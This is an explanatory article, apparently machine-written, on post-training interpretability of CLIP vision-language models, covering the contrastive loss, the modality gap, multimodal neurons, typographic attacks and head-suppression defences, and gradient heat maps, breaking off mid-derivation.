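# Interpreting CLIP after training: methods for frozen vision-language models and their limits

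## CLIP, frozen models and the kinds of analysis they allow

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a method for training an image neural network and a text neural network together so that a picture and a fitting caption receive similar vectors. OpenAI introduced it in January 2021 and released a series of models under the same name. Other groups have since trained their own models from open code, most prominently the OpenCLIP models, and "a CLIP model" can now mean any of them.

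Most people who want to understand a CLIP model get it after training has finished. They download its weights, the millions of numbers set during training, and can then run the model, record what happens inside it and alter a copy. They usually cannot watch it learn. Researchers call a model frozen when they leave its weights unchanged while they study it.

Multimodal language models such as Gemma and Qwen now use image encoders of this type for visual input, according to *MultiInpaintCOCO* (2026), as do robot controllers such as the one in *LaLa-World* (2026). In both cases the encoder is SigLIP 2, a descendant of CLIP with a modified training loss. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) paired 70 image encoders with three small language models. SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP (Meta's reproduction of CLIP) ranked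 at the top, while the best pairing with OpenAI's 2021 encoder came 25th of 210 pairings.

### Two encoders and one loss

An encoder turns an input into a vector of fixed length, its embedding. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP's image encoder and text encoder from scratch on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. The text encoder is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Each encoder ends in a linear projection, a matrix that maps its output into a shared vector space called the joint space. The model then scales each embedding to length one, so the dot product of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them. CLIP's only measure of how well an image and a text match is this cosine, which is 1 if the embeddings point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

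Radford and colleagues had first tried to train a network to predict each caption word by word. Their language model learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 kinds of object, three times more slowly than a simple baseline that predicted only which words a caption contained. Swapping prediction for matching made the baseline another four times as efficient. Matching became the training task, and the loss (the quantity that training drives down) is

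$$
\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}+\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_j\cdot y_i/\tau)}\right]
$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the embeddings of the $i$-th image and its caption, and $N$ is the number of pairs in the batch, the set of examples used in one training step. The left-hand logarithm scores the choice of a caption for image $i$ from all $N$ captions, and the right-hand one scores the choice of an image for caption $i$ from all $N$ images. OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each choice had one right answer and 32,767 wrong ones.

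The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences in cosine similarity count. Training adjusts it along with the weights. OpenAI started $\tau$ at 0.07 and capped the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100 because training became unstable beyond that. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the final value of $\tau$ as 1/100, which means the multiplier ended at the cap.

The formula depends only on how the similarity of matching pairs compares with that of mismatched pairs, so a matching pair with a cosine similarity of 0.3 can still have a low loss if the mismatched pairs score clearly lower. No term in the formula rewards a particular structure inside either encoder, such as a neuron that detects dogs or a component that handles colour. Any such structure is a by-product of learning to match images with captions.

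### Zero-shot classification

A trained CLIP model can perform zero-shot classification, which means sorting images into classes it wasn't specifically trained to recognize. The user writes one caption per class, such as "A photo of a dog", and the model picks the class whose caption has the highest cosine similarity to the image.

Suppose an image has cosines of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.20 with captions that name a dog, a wolf and a car. The model multiplies them by 100, which gives 28, 25 and 20, and converts them to probabilities with the same softmax function that appears in the loss:

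$$
p(\text{dog}) = \frac{e^{28}}{e^{28}+e^{25}+e^{20}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-3}+e^{-8}} \approx 0.952
$$

The wolf gets about 4.7% and the car about 0.03%. Without the factor of 100, the three probabilities would be roughly 35%, 34% and 32%, so most of the apparent confidence comes from the temperature.

These probabilities depend on which captions are included. Removing the dog caption raises the wolf caption's probability from 4.7% to 99.3%, although the image and its cosine with "wolf" stay the same. Several interpretability methods can go wrong in the same way. They name a part of the network by picking the best-scoring phrase from a list, often called a concept pool, and they pick one even when the right phrase is missing.

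On ImageNet, the best of OpenAI's models reached 76.2% this way, matching a ResNet-50 (a standard image classifier) without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that network was trained on. Accuracy depends on how the class names are worded. For example, "crane" alone could mean a bird or a machine, and ImageNet contains both. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points by putting class names into the template "A photo of a {label}." and another 3.5 by averaging the embeddings of 80 templates.

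"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" also describes the text encoder as a network that generates the weights of a linear classifier from text. Each phrase defines a direction in the joint space, and an image's score for the phrase is how far its embedding lies along that direction. CLIP attracts so much interpretability work because an analyst who finds a vector inside the image encoder and can map it into the joint space can then use language to describe it.

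### Inside the image encoder

OpenAI trained eight CLIP models. Five have ResNet image encoders, which use local filters to build up a representation of an image, and three have vision transformers. Many analyses examine the transformers component by component.

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches. ViT-L/14, the largest of OpenAI's three CLIP vision transformers, normally divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. The network turns each patch into a vector and adds a code for its position. It also includes one more vector, the class token, which starts out the same for every image and later serves as the output.

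These 257 vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A layer does not overwrite them. It computes updates and adds them to what is already there, and the running total goes by the name of residual stream. Each layer makes two updates:

- Attention moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads in parallel. For the class token, a head computes a weight for each of the 257 positions, with the weights summing to one, and adds in the correspondingly weighted mixture of what it reads there.
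- The MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network, then processes each position on its own and moves nothing between them.

After the last layer the model keeps the class token, discards the patch vectors and multiplies by the projection matrix $P$ to reach the joint space. Because every update is an addition, the result splits into a sum, which Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, write as

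$$
M_{\text{image}}(I) = P\,[Z^0]_{cls} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P\,[\mathrm{MSA}^l]_{cls} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P\,[\mathrm{MLP}^l]_{cls}
$$

Here $M_{\text{image}}(I)$ is the embedding of image $I$ before it is scaled to length one, $Z^0$ is the initial state of the residual stream, $\mathrm{MSA}^l$ is the attention update of layer $l$, and the subscript $cls$ selects the class token. The formula omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step treated separately. Each term is the direct effect of one component, which is what that component adds straight to the output. The direct effect excludes any influence the component has through later layers, which read from the residual stream.

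To find out whether a component matters, analysts often use mean-ablation. They replace the component's output with its average over a dataset and measure how far the model's performance falls. This keeps what the component contributes equally to every image and removes what varies between images. Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated the direct effects of all the MLPs at once in an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, using averages from the ImageNet validation images. Zero-shot accuracy fell from 75.25% to 74.12%.

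The experiment cut only the MLPs' direct contribution to the output. The MLPs still fed the later attention layers exactly as before, so the result doesn't show that they do little. When reading any ablation result, it helps to check which path the analysts cut.

### The modality gap

It would be natural to expect that in a joint space a photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" lie side by side. They do not. Image embeddings occupy one region and text embeddings another, and Liang and colleagues named the separation the modality gap. They define it as the difference between the two centres,

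$$
\vec{\Delta}_{\text{gap}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i
$$

and in CLIP, with 5,000 image-caption pairs from the MS-COCO dataset, its length was 0.82, on a sphere of radius 1.

Within each region the embeddings crowd together. The average cosine similarity between two embeddings, regardless of content, was 0.47 for CLIP's image encoder and 0.51 for its text encoder. Two unrelated images can therefore easily score higher with each other than the dog in the worked example scored with its own caption (0.28). Classification still works because it only ranks captions against one another, so an offset that all captions share largely cancels out. The offset doesn't cancel in this way when an analyst treats a vector from the image side as a text embedding, and it can distort the result.

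Researchers still disagree about why the gap exists. Liang and colleagues found it even in untrained models, where two randomly initialised encoders map their inputs into different narrow cones. The contrastive loss then keeps the cones apart. In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) removed the differences in both initialisation and data type by giving two small vision transformers identical initial weights and training them to match two altered views of the same handwritten digit. At a temperature of 0.01, the value CLIP reaches in training, the two sets of embeddings overlapped at the start and then separated immediately. At high temperatures, the loss did not produce the gap. This is good evidence that the loss alone can create a gap, though an experiment on digits cannot show how much of CLIP's gap arises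 this way. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes from earlier work, including mismatched training pairs and insufficient training.

An analyst can't treat the gap as simply a defect to subtract. According to the same paper, two attempts to narrow it after training showed that performance on other tasks may get worse. Liang and colleagues improved some zero-shot results by widening it.

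### Before, during and after training

Measuring the gap required a trained model and a few thousand captioned images. Mager and colleagues wanted to find its cause, so they had to train their own encoders. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) divides interpretability methods in general along similar lines, by when they are applied relative to training.

Post-hoc interpretability studies a model as it is after training. Developmental interpretability follows a model through training, usually using checkpoints (copies of the weights saved part-way), to see when internal structures form. Intrinsic interpretability starts before training, when designers choose an architecture or training procedure that should make the model easier to interpret, for instance by encouraging each unit to respond to only one thing. Developmental and intrinsic work both need access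 to a training run, and can be grouped together as "training-time interpretability".

Supporters of the intrinsic and post-hoc approaches disagree about whether explanations are faithful, meaning that they match what the model actually computes. According to *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024), the intrinsic side holds that only models designed to be explained can be explained, and that a convincing but false explanation of a black box is dangerous. The post-hoc side thinks black-box models are difficult but possible to explain, and values methods that work on the models people use. Madsen and colleagues think both sides have taken faithfulness too much for granted.

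The objection to treating attention weights as an intrinsic explanation also applies to CLIP. The weights measure how much a head draws from each position, but before a late layer computes them, earlier layers have already mixed information across positions. A large weight on the top-left patch shows that the head read the vector stored there, and that vector may by then describe something elsewhere in the picture.

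Analysing CLIP after training is more practical than redesigning it to be interpretable. OpenAI's largest CLIP vision transformer took 12 days to train on 256 graphics processors, and few people who want to understand such a model can afford to train another with a design that is easier to interpret. Explaining a redesigned model also would not explain the one already in use.

### What comes with the weights, and what does not

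An analyst can read a frozen model's weights and, for any image or text, its activations, which are the intermediate vectors the network computes. The analyst can also compute gradients, which measure how much an output would change if a pixel or an activation changed slightly. The analyst can edit a copy of the model and compare it with the original as often as needed, which a neuroscientist can't do with a living brain.

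Researchers may not have the training data they would need to check whether an odd association was common in the captions. They may also lack the checkpoints that would show the order in which abilities appeared. They almost never have other models trained with the same recipe but a different random starting point or slightly different data. Comparing such models would show which results the recipe produces reliably and which occurred only once.

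How much is missing depends on the model. OpenAI published CLIP's code and weights but kept its 400 million training pairs private. It did say that it searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and included at most 20,000 pairs per query. *Demystifying CLIP Data*, the paper behind MetaCLIP, built a new collection on the same principle and released the curation code. A ViT-B model trained on 400 million of these pairs reached 70.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 68.3% for OpenAI's. The new collection imitates OpenAI's method well, but it doesn't show which pairs OpenAI's model was trained on.

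OpenCLIP is the main open alternative. In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) trained models with OpenAI's architectures on LAION-2B, a public set of 2.32 billion English image-text pairs, and released the code and weights. The two versions of ViT-L/14 have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, 75.5% for OpenAI's and 75.2% for OpenCLIP's. But when searching for the MS-COCO image that matches a caption, OpenCLIP's version ranks it in the top five 71.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's. Cherti and colleagues suspect that the training data causes this gap, because the architectures are identical and changing the batch size made a difference of at most half a percentage point. An interpretability finding about one ViT-L/14 may therefore not hold for the other, even though their ImageNet scores are nearly equal.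 The MLP result above, for example, concerns networks trained on LAION.

The LAION dataset is also public only in a limited sense. LAION, the German non-profit organisation behind it, distributes links rather than the images themselves. It used OpenAI's CLIP to discard pairs that seemed mismatched, so the open dataset depends partly on a closed model. LAION withdrew the parent collection in December 2023, after researchers found links to suspected child sexual abuse material in it, and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION, in August 2024. Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025) downloaded Re-LAION's English research subset for *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, but about 30% of the links were dead, which left 1.4 billion pairs. Anyone who wants to inspect an OpenCLIP model's training data today can therefore get only a close but incomplete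 copy.

Nezhurina and colleagues also partly filled the gap in checkpoints by training open CLIP models in 15 configurations, from small to very large, and releasing the intermediate checkpoints. In their main series they ran each combination of model size and training length only once, so an analyst can follow a run but can't see how much a second one might have differed.

### Four operations on a frozen model

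Nearly everything that analysts do with a frozen CLIP model comes down to one of four operations, or a combination of them.

| Operation | What the analyst does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Observing responses | Runs a chosen set of images or texts (a probing dataset) through the model and records when a part becomes active | What does this part respond to? |
| Decomposing the computation | Splits an output into contributions from layers, heads, patches or pixels | Where did this output come from? |
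| Fitting an auxiliary model | Trains a small second model on stored activations | What information can one read out of these activations? |
| Intervening | Changes a part in a copy, for example by mean-ablation, and runs it again | Does the output depend on this part? |

Errors tend to arise when an analyst uses one operation to answer a question that requires another. Observation covers only the probing dataset, so an analyst who tests a neuron only on photographs may miss that it responds just as strongly to drawings or written words. A decomposition into direct effects adds up correctly by construction, but it attributes each effect to the last component in a chain and doesn't show the earlier components that supplied its input.

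Auxiliary models carry a subtler risk, because they can detect information that CLIP doesn't use. The simplest is a linear probe, a classifier that tries to predict some property, such as the time of day in a photograph, from the activations. If it succeeds, the information is present, but CLIP may not use it when comparing the image with a caption, and Bereska and Gavves stress that probing alone cannot show whether it does. Sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct activations from a few active units at a time, are more elaborate but have the same limitation.

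Intervention comes closest to testing faithfulness. Bereska and Gavves recommend pairing it with observational methods, so that researchers use observation to find a candidate, then change it and check whether the predicted effect follows. But an edit can push the network into a state that no real image would produce, and the resulting damage is then weak evidence about how the network normally works. Other components may also compensate for a removed one, making a component that normally matters look unnecessary.

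## Neurons that respond to pictures and written words

Two months after OpenAI announced CLIP, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) described single units in the model's image encoder that respond to the same subject in photographs, in drawings and as a written name. The paper called them multimodal neurons, after a finding from neuroscience. In 2005, researchers had found a cell in a human brain that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and the text "Halle Berry". The neurons in CLIP respond to words that appear in the image, and the text encoder plays no role.

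The team mostly studied RN50-x4, a mid-sized CLIP model whose image encoder is a ResNet. A neuron here is one of the filters the network passes over the image, and its activation measures how strongly the filter's pattern is present. The team examined the last layer of filters, which has about 2,560 neurons. Neuron 244 responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comic-book drawings of him, and to the written word "spider". A person-detecting neuron in Inception-V1, an older image classifier, responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawn faces or to text.

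### Finding out what a neuron responds to

The simplest way to study a neuron is to rank the images in a probing dataset by how strongly they activate it and look at the top ones. These are real pictures, which is an advantage, but the analyst has to guess which of their shared features the neuron responds to. For example, a neuron whose top images all show beaches might respond to sand, to sea or to holidays.

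Feature visualization generates an image instead of searching for an existing one. The analyst starts with random noise, runs it through the network, and uses the gradient to shift every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the neuron's activation, then repeats these steps many times on the updated image. Extra terms in the objective keep the image from turning into static. If the method works, the final image exaggerates whatever activates the neuron.

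A neuron that responds to faces, drawings and text poses a problem for this procedure, because the optimiser tends to mix the cases into nonsense or to show only one. Goh and colleagues therefore steered it towards a theme, such as faces or text, by maximising

$$
f(g(x)) + w^{\top}\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big)
$$

Here $x$ is the image, $g(x)$ is the set of activations in an early layer, and $f$ is the rest of the network up to the neuron. The vector $w$ comes from a linear probe trained to tell images of the chosen theme from ordinary ones. The product $g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))$ estimates how much each early activation contributes to the neuron, so the second term rewards contributions that also fit the theme. Because the analyst chooses the theme, a face in a face-themed picture partly results from that choice. The method also worked poorly on the largest CLIP models, and the team could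 not explain why.

To test more directly whether neurons respond to written words, the team turned English words into images and recorded which images activated each neuron most. They combined all three kinds of evidence to judge a sample of 50 neurons. They considered 76% interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another 18% responded to several unrelated but recognisable things, and the team could not make sense of the remaining 6%. These figures depend on the team's own judgement of what counts as a sensible label.

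### Weak responses as well as strong ones

Ranking images by activation shows only the extreme end of a neuron's behaviour. For a few neurons, the team sampled images at every level of activation, from strongly negative to strongly positive, and had a person sort them into categories without seeing the activations.

The most detailed case is a neuron for Donald Trump, the only person for whom the researchers found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. Among about 650 labelled images, more than 90% of those that activated the neuron beyond 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. This means that very strong activation usually indicates a Trump-related image, but it doesn't show how reliably pictures of Trump activate the neuron. To test that, the researchers searched the web for photographs of eleven public figures giving speeches and compared the neuron's responses. Photographs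 of Trump produced the strongest responses, and those of close associates such as Mike Pence produced weaker ones.

Labelling the full range of activations changed the interpretation of another neuron, which responds to East Africa. Its strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols, so an analyst who looked only at the top images would have called it a detector of national symbols. At medium strength, which is much more common, it responded mostly to the ethnicity of the people shown.

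These tests are all observational, and the only published intervention on neurons concerned emotions. The team used an approximation of the network's last step to work out which image neurons contribute to phrases such as "I feel jealous". To check the results, they fed in a blank image, artificially raised the activation of the top neuron for each emotion and confirmed that the score of the matching emotion word went up.

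### A written label changes the classification

If a neuron responds to the word "spider" much as it does to a picture of one, writing the word on another object might change how CLIP classifies that object. The team put wrong labels on household objects and found that this often changed the classification. They called this a typographic attack. It requires only pen and paper, unlike most ways of fooling an image classifier.

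The attack pastes a word at the same eight positions on each image, and was tested on 1,000 ImageNet validation images. It counted as successful if the model ranked the intended wrong class first only when the text was present. In one example, the model's top guess for a photograph of a chihuahua was "Chihuahua", at 17.5%. With "pizza" written across the photograph, "pizza" got 83.7% and "Chihuahua" 1.5%.

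| Text added | Intended wrong class | Share of pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The best attack succeeded 97% of the time. These rates come from a linear probe for the ImageNet classes, which classified 74.2% of images correctly when no text was added. Zero-shot classification is vulnerable too. CLIP was wrong very often when asked for the colour of colour words printed in the wrong colour. People also find this task hard (the Stroop effect), but they can slow down to get it right.

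The failure is partly due to the task, which makes the classifier choose one class name. A photograph of an apple with "iPod" written on it is related to iPods, and the classifier cannot answer "an apple with a misleading note". Still, anyone who uses CLIP to sort objects needs it to pick the apple.

### Do the neurons cause the error?

OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the same research, gives a causal explanation. Neuron 1330 responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and the article says that forcing it to fire makes the model classify a dog as a piggy bank. But the team made it fire by writing on the picture of the dog, which changes many neurons at once, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of neuron 1330.

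Their explanation has some support because it led to attacks that worked. The team found the texts for "piggy bank", "waste container" and "Siamese cat" by searching for neurons sensitive to particular words. They also built an ImageNet classifier that used an average of only three neurons per class. The right class was among its top five guesses 56.4% of the time, so a few abstract neurons can provide much of the information needed to classify an image. If a classifier has learned that neuron 1330 indicates piggy banks, anything else that activates the neuron should also make it more likely to answer "piggy bank".

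The other attack words, including "pizza", "rifle" and "shark", came from a brute-force search through ImageNet's class names, which required no knowledge of neurons. The idea for the attack did not come from inspecting neurons either. According to the paper's author credits, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, proposed it after the discovery that CLIP was using text to classify images. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* does not test whether the error goes away when the neuron is held at its usual level while the text is present, so the neuron could be a cause of the mistake or simply another result of CLIP's ability to read. The paper also states that such attacks work only on models with multimodal neurons, but its experiments include no model that can read without such neurons.

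*Language-biased image classification* (2022) reports that superimposed words disturb CLIP's classifications regardless of how closely their meaning relates to the picture. It also compares the similarity structure of words and pictures in the image encoder, meaning which items the encoder represents as alike, and finds that the two do not share a representation. Shared neurons could still explain the disturbance, since a few of them could change a classification even if most of the representation differs. But the finding makes it risky to infer from a few striking neurons that the encoder as a whole represents a word and its object as the same thing.

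*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports that directly modulating multimodal neurons in a language model that receives images can remove concepts from the captions it writes.

### Can feature visualizations be trusted?

Feature visualizations, the images made by optimisation, are the weakest part of the evidence about neurons. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that these images can have nothing to do with what a unit does on real photographs.

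The researchers first built networks designed to produce misleading visualizations. For example, a network can combine a unit that responds to feathers, another that responds to donuts, and a small classifier that tells photographs from the synthetic images that arise during optimization. The classifier was right 99.49% of the time. A few connecting units then pass on the feather signal for photographs and the donut signal for everything else, so the combined unit detects feathers in practice but its visualization shows a donut. When the researchers did this to the whole last layer of Inception-V1, ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, they used a different method to make all 512 units of a layer produce nearly the same visualization, with no change in accuracy.

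A second experiment matters more here because it used an unaltered Inception-V1, and nobody has suggested that OpenAI tampered with CLIP in this way. If a visualization of the "cat" unit explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as a photograph of a cat does. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the visualization's activations resembled those of cat photographs only about as much as the activations of photographs from unrelated classes did. The similarity rose only in the last third.

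The third argument is mathematical. A visualization at best reveals the inputs at which a unit's response $f$ is highest and lowest, and the values it takes there. Suppose an analyst has some rule $D$ for predicting the unit's response to every other image from this information $\Phi$. Geirhos and colleagues prove that for every neural-network unit there is another, $f'$, with exactly the same $\Phi$ for which

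$$
\lVert f' - D(\Phi)\rVert_\infty \;\ge\; \frac{f'_{\max}-f'_{\min}}{2}
$$

The worst error is at least half the unit's range, which is no better than always guessing the midpoint. Unless the analyst already knows a lot about the unit, nothing in the method guarantees that a visualization won't mislead, though the result doesn't show that visualizations usually do.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm them. The evidence for the Spider-Man neuron meets that standard well, since real photographs, drawings and images of words all activate it. The blind labelling of the Trump neuron is stronger evidence because it covers the full range of responses and uses no synthetic images. Deliberate tampering could defeat either check, since Geirhos and colleagues point out that an adversary can also manipulate a unit's top-ranked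 images. Checking what a neuron responds to also cannot show that the typographic error depends on that neuron.

### Finding the attention heads that carry text

Later researchers ran the missing kind of experiment on attention heads in vision transformers rather than on neurons in a ResNet. The class token can get information from the patches where a word appears only through attention. If a few heads carry most of this information, an analyst can shut them off.

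In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) studied five OpenCLIP models, from ViT-B to ViT-bigG. They pasted wrong class names onto images from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and trained linear probes on the class token after each layer to predict either the object or the written word. Accuracy for the object rose gradually through the network, while accuracy for the word stayed low in the early layers, climbed sharply in the second half and ended above 99% in every model. Attention layers raised the accuracy of both probes and MLP layers tended to lower it, so the team concentrated on the attention heads.

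They scored each head by how much it attends to text. For this they added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs, so that they knew which patches contained it, and computed

$$
T_h=\sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{t\in\text{text}}A_{h,t}(x)}{\sum_{t}A_{h,t}(x)}
$$

where $A_{h,t}(x)$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to patch $t$ when it updates the class token for image $x$. The fraction is the share of the head's attention to patches that goes to the text. In ViT-B most heads showed no preference, and a few scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, all of them in the second half of the network.

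The team then removed heads one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring. They kept a removal only if it improved accuracy on images with misleading text, and they stopped when accuracy on ordinary images had fallen by one percentage point or when ten heads in a row had failed to help. To remove a head, they zeroed its contribution to the class token and left its updates to the patches unchanged. They did this without any training or changes to the weights.

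A high attention weight doesn't reveal what a head takes from a patch. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, included the content as well. They picked random directions in a head's output space and computed, for each patch $j$,

$$
\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j}=A_j\,(V_j-F)
$$

Here $A_j$ is the attention weight on the patch, $s_j$ is that weight before normalisation, $V_j$ is the patch's value along the chosen direction, and $F$ is the head's total output along it. Suppose a text patch has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 5, and a blank patch has a weight of 0.8 and a value of 0. The total output is 1, so the text patch scores $0.2\times(5-1)=0.8$ and the blank patch scores $0.8\times(0-1)=-0.8$. Judged by attention alone, the blank patch would look four times as important. A head's final score compares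 the positive scores on text patches with those elsewhere, and the method selects heads that stand out from others in their layer. It needed 1,280 images and less than a minute of computing per model.

One version of the same group's next method uses no artificial text. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained small networks, related to sparse autoencoders, that break each head's output into a few active features. For each feature, they collected the images that activate it most and measured how similar those images are to one another. The images for a duck feature are pictures of ducks, whereas those for a writing feature include product labels, watermarks and street signs that otherwise have little in common. Heads whose features are activated by dissimilar images are therefore likely to carry text. Both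 of the group's methods suppress a chosen head by making the class token attend only to itself in that head, which blocks information from the image patches.

### Gains and losses

Hufe and colleagues report the following accuracies, in percent. Arrows show the change when they removed the chosen heads. The blurring column shows a different defence, which leaves the model intact and uses a text detector to find and blur any writing in the image.

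| Model | Heads removed | Images with misleading text | Same images, text blurred instead | Ordinary images | Recognising written words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9 → 66.8 | 68.5 | 74.4 → 75.0 | 55.5 → 25.0 |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9 → 72.2 | 75.1 | 79.8 → 79.5 | 65.8 → 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1 → 75.3 | 80.0 | 83.7 → 83.4 | 63.5 → 51.3 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7 → 68.8 | 79.6 | 83.2 → 82.6 | 65.1 → 51.4 |
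| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9 → 78.6 | 80.8 | 85.1 → 84.7 | 74.8 → 54.5 |

The search chose heads whose removal helped on images like those in the third column, so part of the gain there comes from how the heads were selected. Three other image collections, mostly showing objects with misleading notes attached, are a fairer test. Accuracy rose by 9 to 31 points on all three for every model, although two of the collections have fewer than 200 images. The method also helped a medical model for skin lesions. On one melanoma dataset, added text cut accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and removing the heads raised it to 81.4%.

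Removing the heads barely affects ordinary object recognition. The largest loss in these general tests was 1.7 points, for ViT-L on aircraft types. However, it greatly reduces the ability to read, as the last column shows, so the altered models are a poor choice wherever signs or labels matter. Blurring protected all five models better than removing heads did and lowered scores on ordinary images by at most 0.3 points, but it requires running a text detector on every image.

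The newer scoring methods recover more accuracy. On RTA-100, a set of 1,000 typographic attacks, Liu and colleagues raised average accuracy across five models from 55.1% to 71.7%, while Dyslexify reached 67.0% with the same small amount of data. The label-free method's largest gain was 46.9 points, for ViT-H on one of the small collections of notes. It also had the largest loss on ordinary images, 3.3 points for ViT-bigG. Liu and colleagues reduced this loss to 0.4 points by suppressing a head only when its output was unusually large compared with its output on text-free images. They did not measure how much reading ability their method removes.

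### What the suppression shows about the heads

Removing components can improve a score for reasons unrelated to what those components do, for instance because disturbing the network happens to help. Two experiments make that unlikely here. Hufe and colleagues varied how strongly the chosen heads attended to the patches, without deleting anything. The attacks became more effective when this attention was increased and less effective when it was reduced. Liu and colleagues compared their selection in each model with 20 random sets of the same number of late-layer heads. Removing the selected heads raised accuracy on attacked images by 12.8 to 23.3 points, while random removal changed it by −5.1 to +7.9 points on average. The selection beat even the best random set in every model, though only by 0.2 points in ViT-bigG. Random removal also did much more harm to accuracy on ordinary images.

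So these heads carry much, but not all, of the misleading signal to the class token. Blurring the word makes it unreadable but leaves the object partly covered, so accuracy on blurred images is a rough upper limit for any defence that works by ignoring text. Relative to that limit, removing the heads recovered about 92% of the lost accuracy in ViT-B but only 67% in ViT-G. The altered ViT-H, ViT-G and ViT-bigG could also still recognise more than half of the written words in the reading test, so some text must reach the output by other routes.

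It is also unclear how much the heads respond to the meaning of words. When Liu and colleagues replaced real words with scrambled characters, their text score ranked the heads almost identically in ViT-B (a rank correlation of 0.98) and similarly in ViT-H (0.79). The score evidently picks out heads that respond to the look of writing. It doesn't show where in the network the letters of "pizza" come to be represented much like a picture of pizza. Earlier layers may do this within the patches, with the heads only copying the result.

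Many multimodal language models use the patches directly, so shutting off a head's contribution to the class token leaves the text in the patches, where the language model can still use it. Liu and colleagues therefore silenced the heads completely in the image encoders of three model families and tested the models on questions about images with misleading text. Average accuracy rose by about 1 to 1.7 points in Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 and hardly at all in InternVL3.5. In the group's later comparison, removing random heads from the same layers worked about as well on the easy and medium questions, and removing the chosen heads worked better only on the hard ones. Locating specific heads, which works for CLIP's own classifications, therefore helps only weakly, if at all, in these multimodal models.

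None of these studies tested the original explanation. They used vision transformers trained on LAION data, while neuron 1330 is in RN50-x4, a ResNet that OpenAI trained on its own collection. OpenAI has released the weights of RN50-x4, so anyone could test the explanation directly by writing "$$$" on a picture of a dog, holding neuron 1330 at its average activation and checking whether the model still classifies the picture as "piggy bank".

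## Heat maps for the match between an image and a caption

The head-removal experiments located parts of CLIP that matter across thousands of images. To explain why the model matched one photograph with one caption, people usually use a heat map, which colours each part of the image by its estimated contribution to the similarity score. Such a map could show that CLIP recognised a dog mainly from its lead, but a map can look just as convincing when it is wrong.

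In *Grad-ECLIP*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive a heat map over the image from the gradient of CLIP's image-caption matching score. The same steps also give a map over the words of the caption.

### From the score to the map

The starting point is the cosine similarity $S$ between the image embedding and the text embedding. Since only the class token goes on to the joint space, the patches in the last layer can affect $S$ only through what it draws from them by attention:

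$$
o=\sum_i a_i v_i,\qquad a_i=\mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q\cdot k_i}{\sqrt{C}}\right)
$$

Here $v_i$ is the content that patch $i$ contributes, $k_i$ is a key that describes the patch, $q$ is the class token's query, and $C$ is the number of channels (components) in these vectors. The better $k_i$ fits $q$, the larger the patch's weight $a_i$.

The score $S$ is a nonlinear function of $o$, so Zhao and colleagues approximate it linearly. They weight each channel $c$ by the gradient of the score, $w_c=\partial S/\partial o_c$. The approximate score is then a sum over patches, where patch $i$ contributes $a_i\sum_c w_c v_{ic}$.

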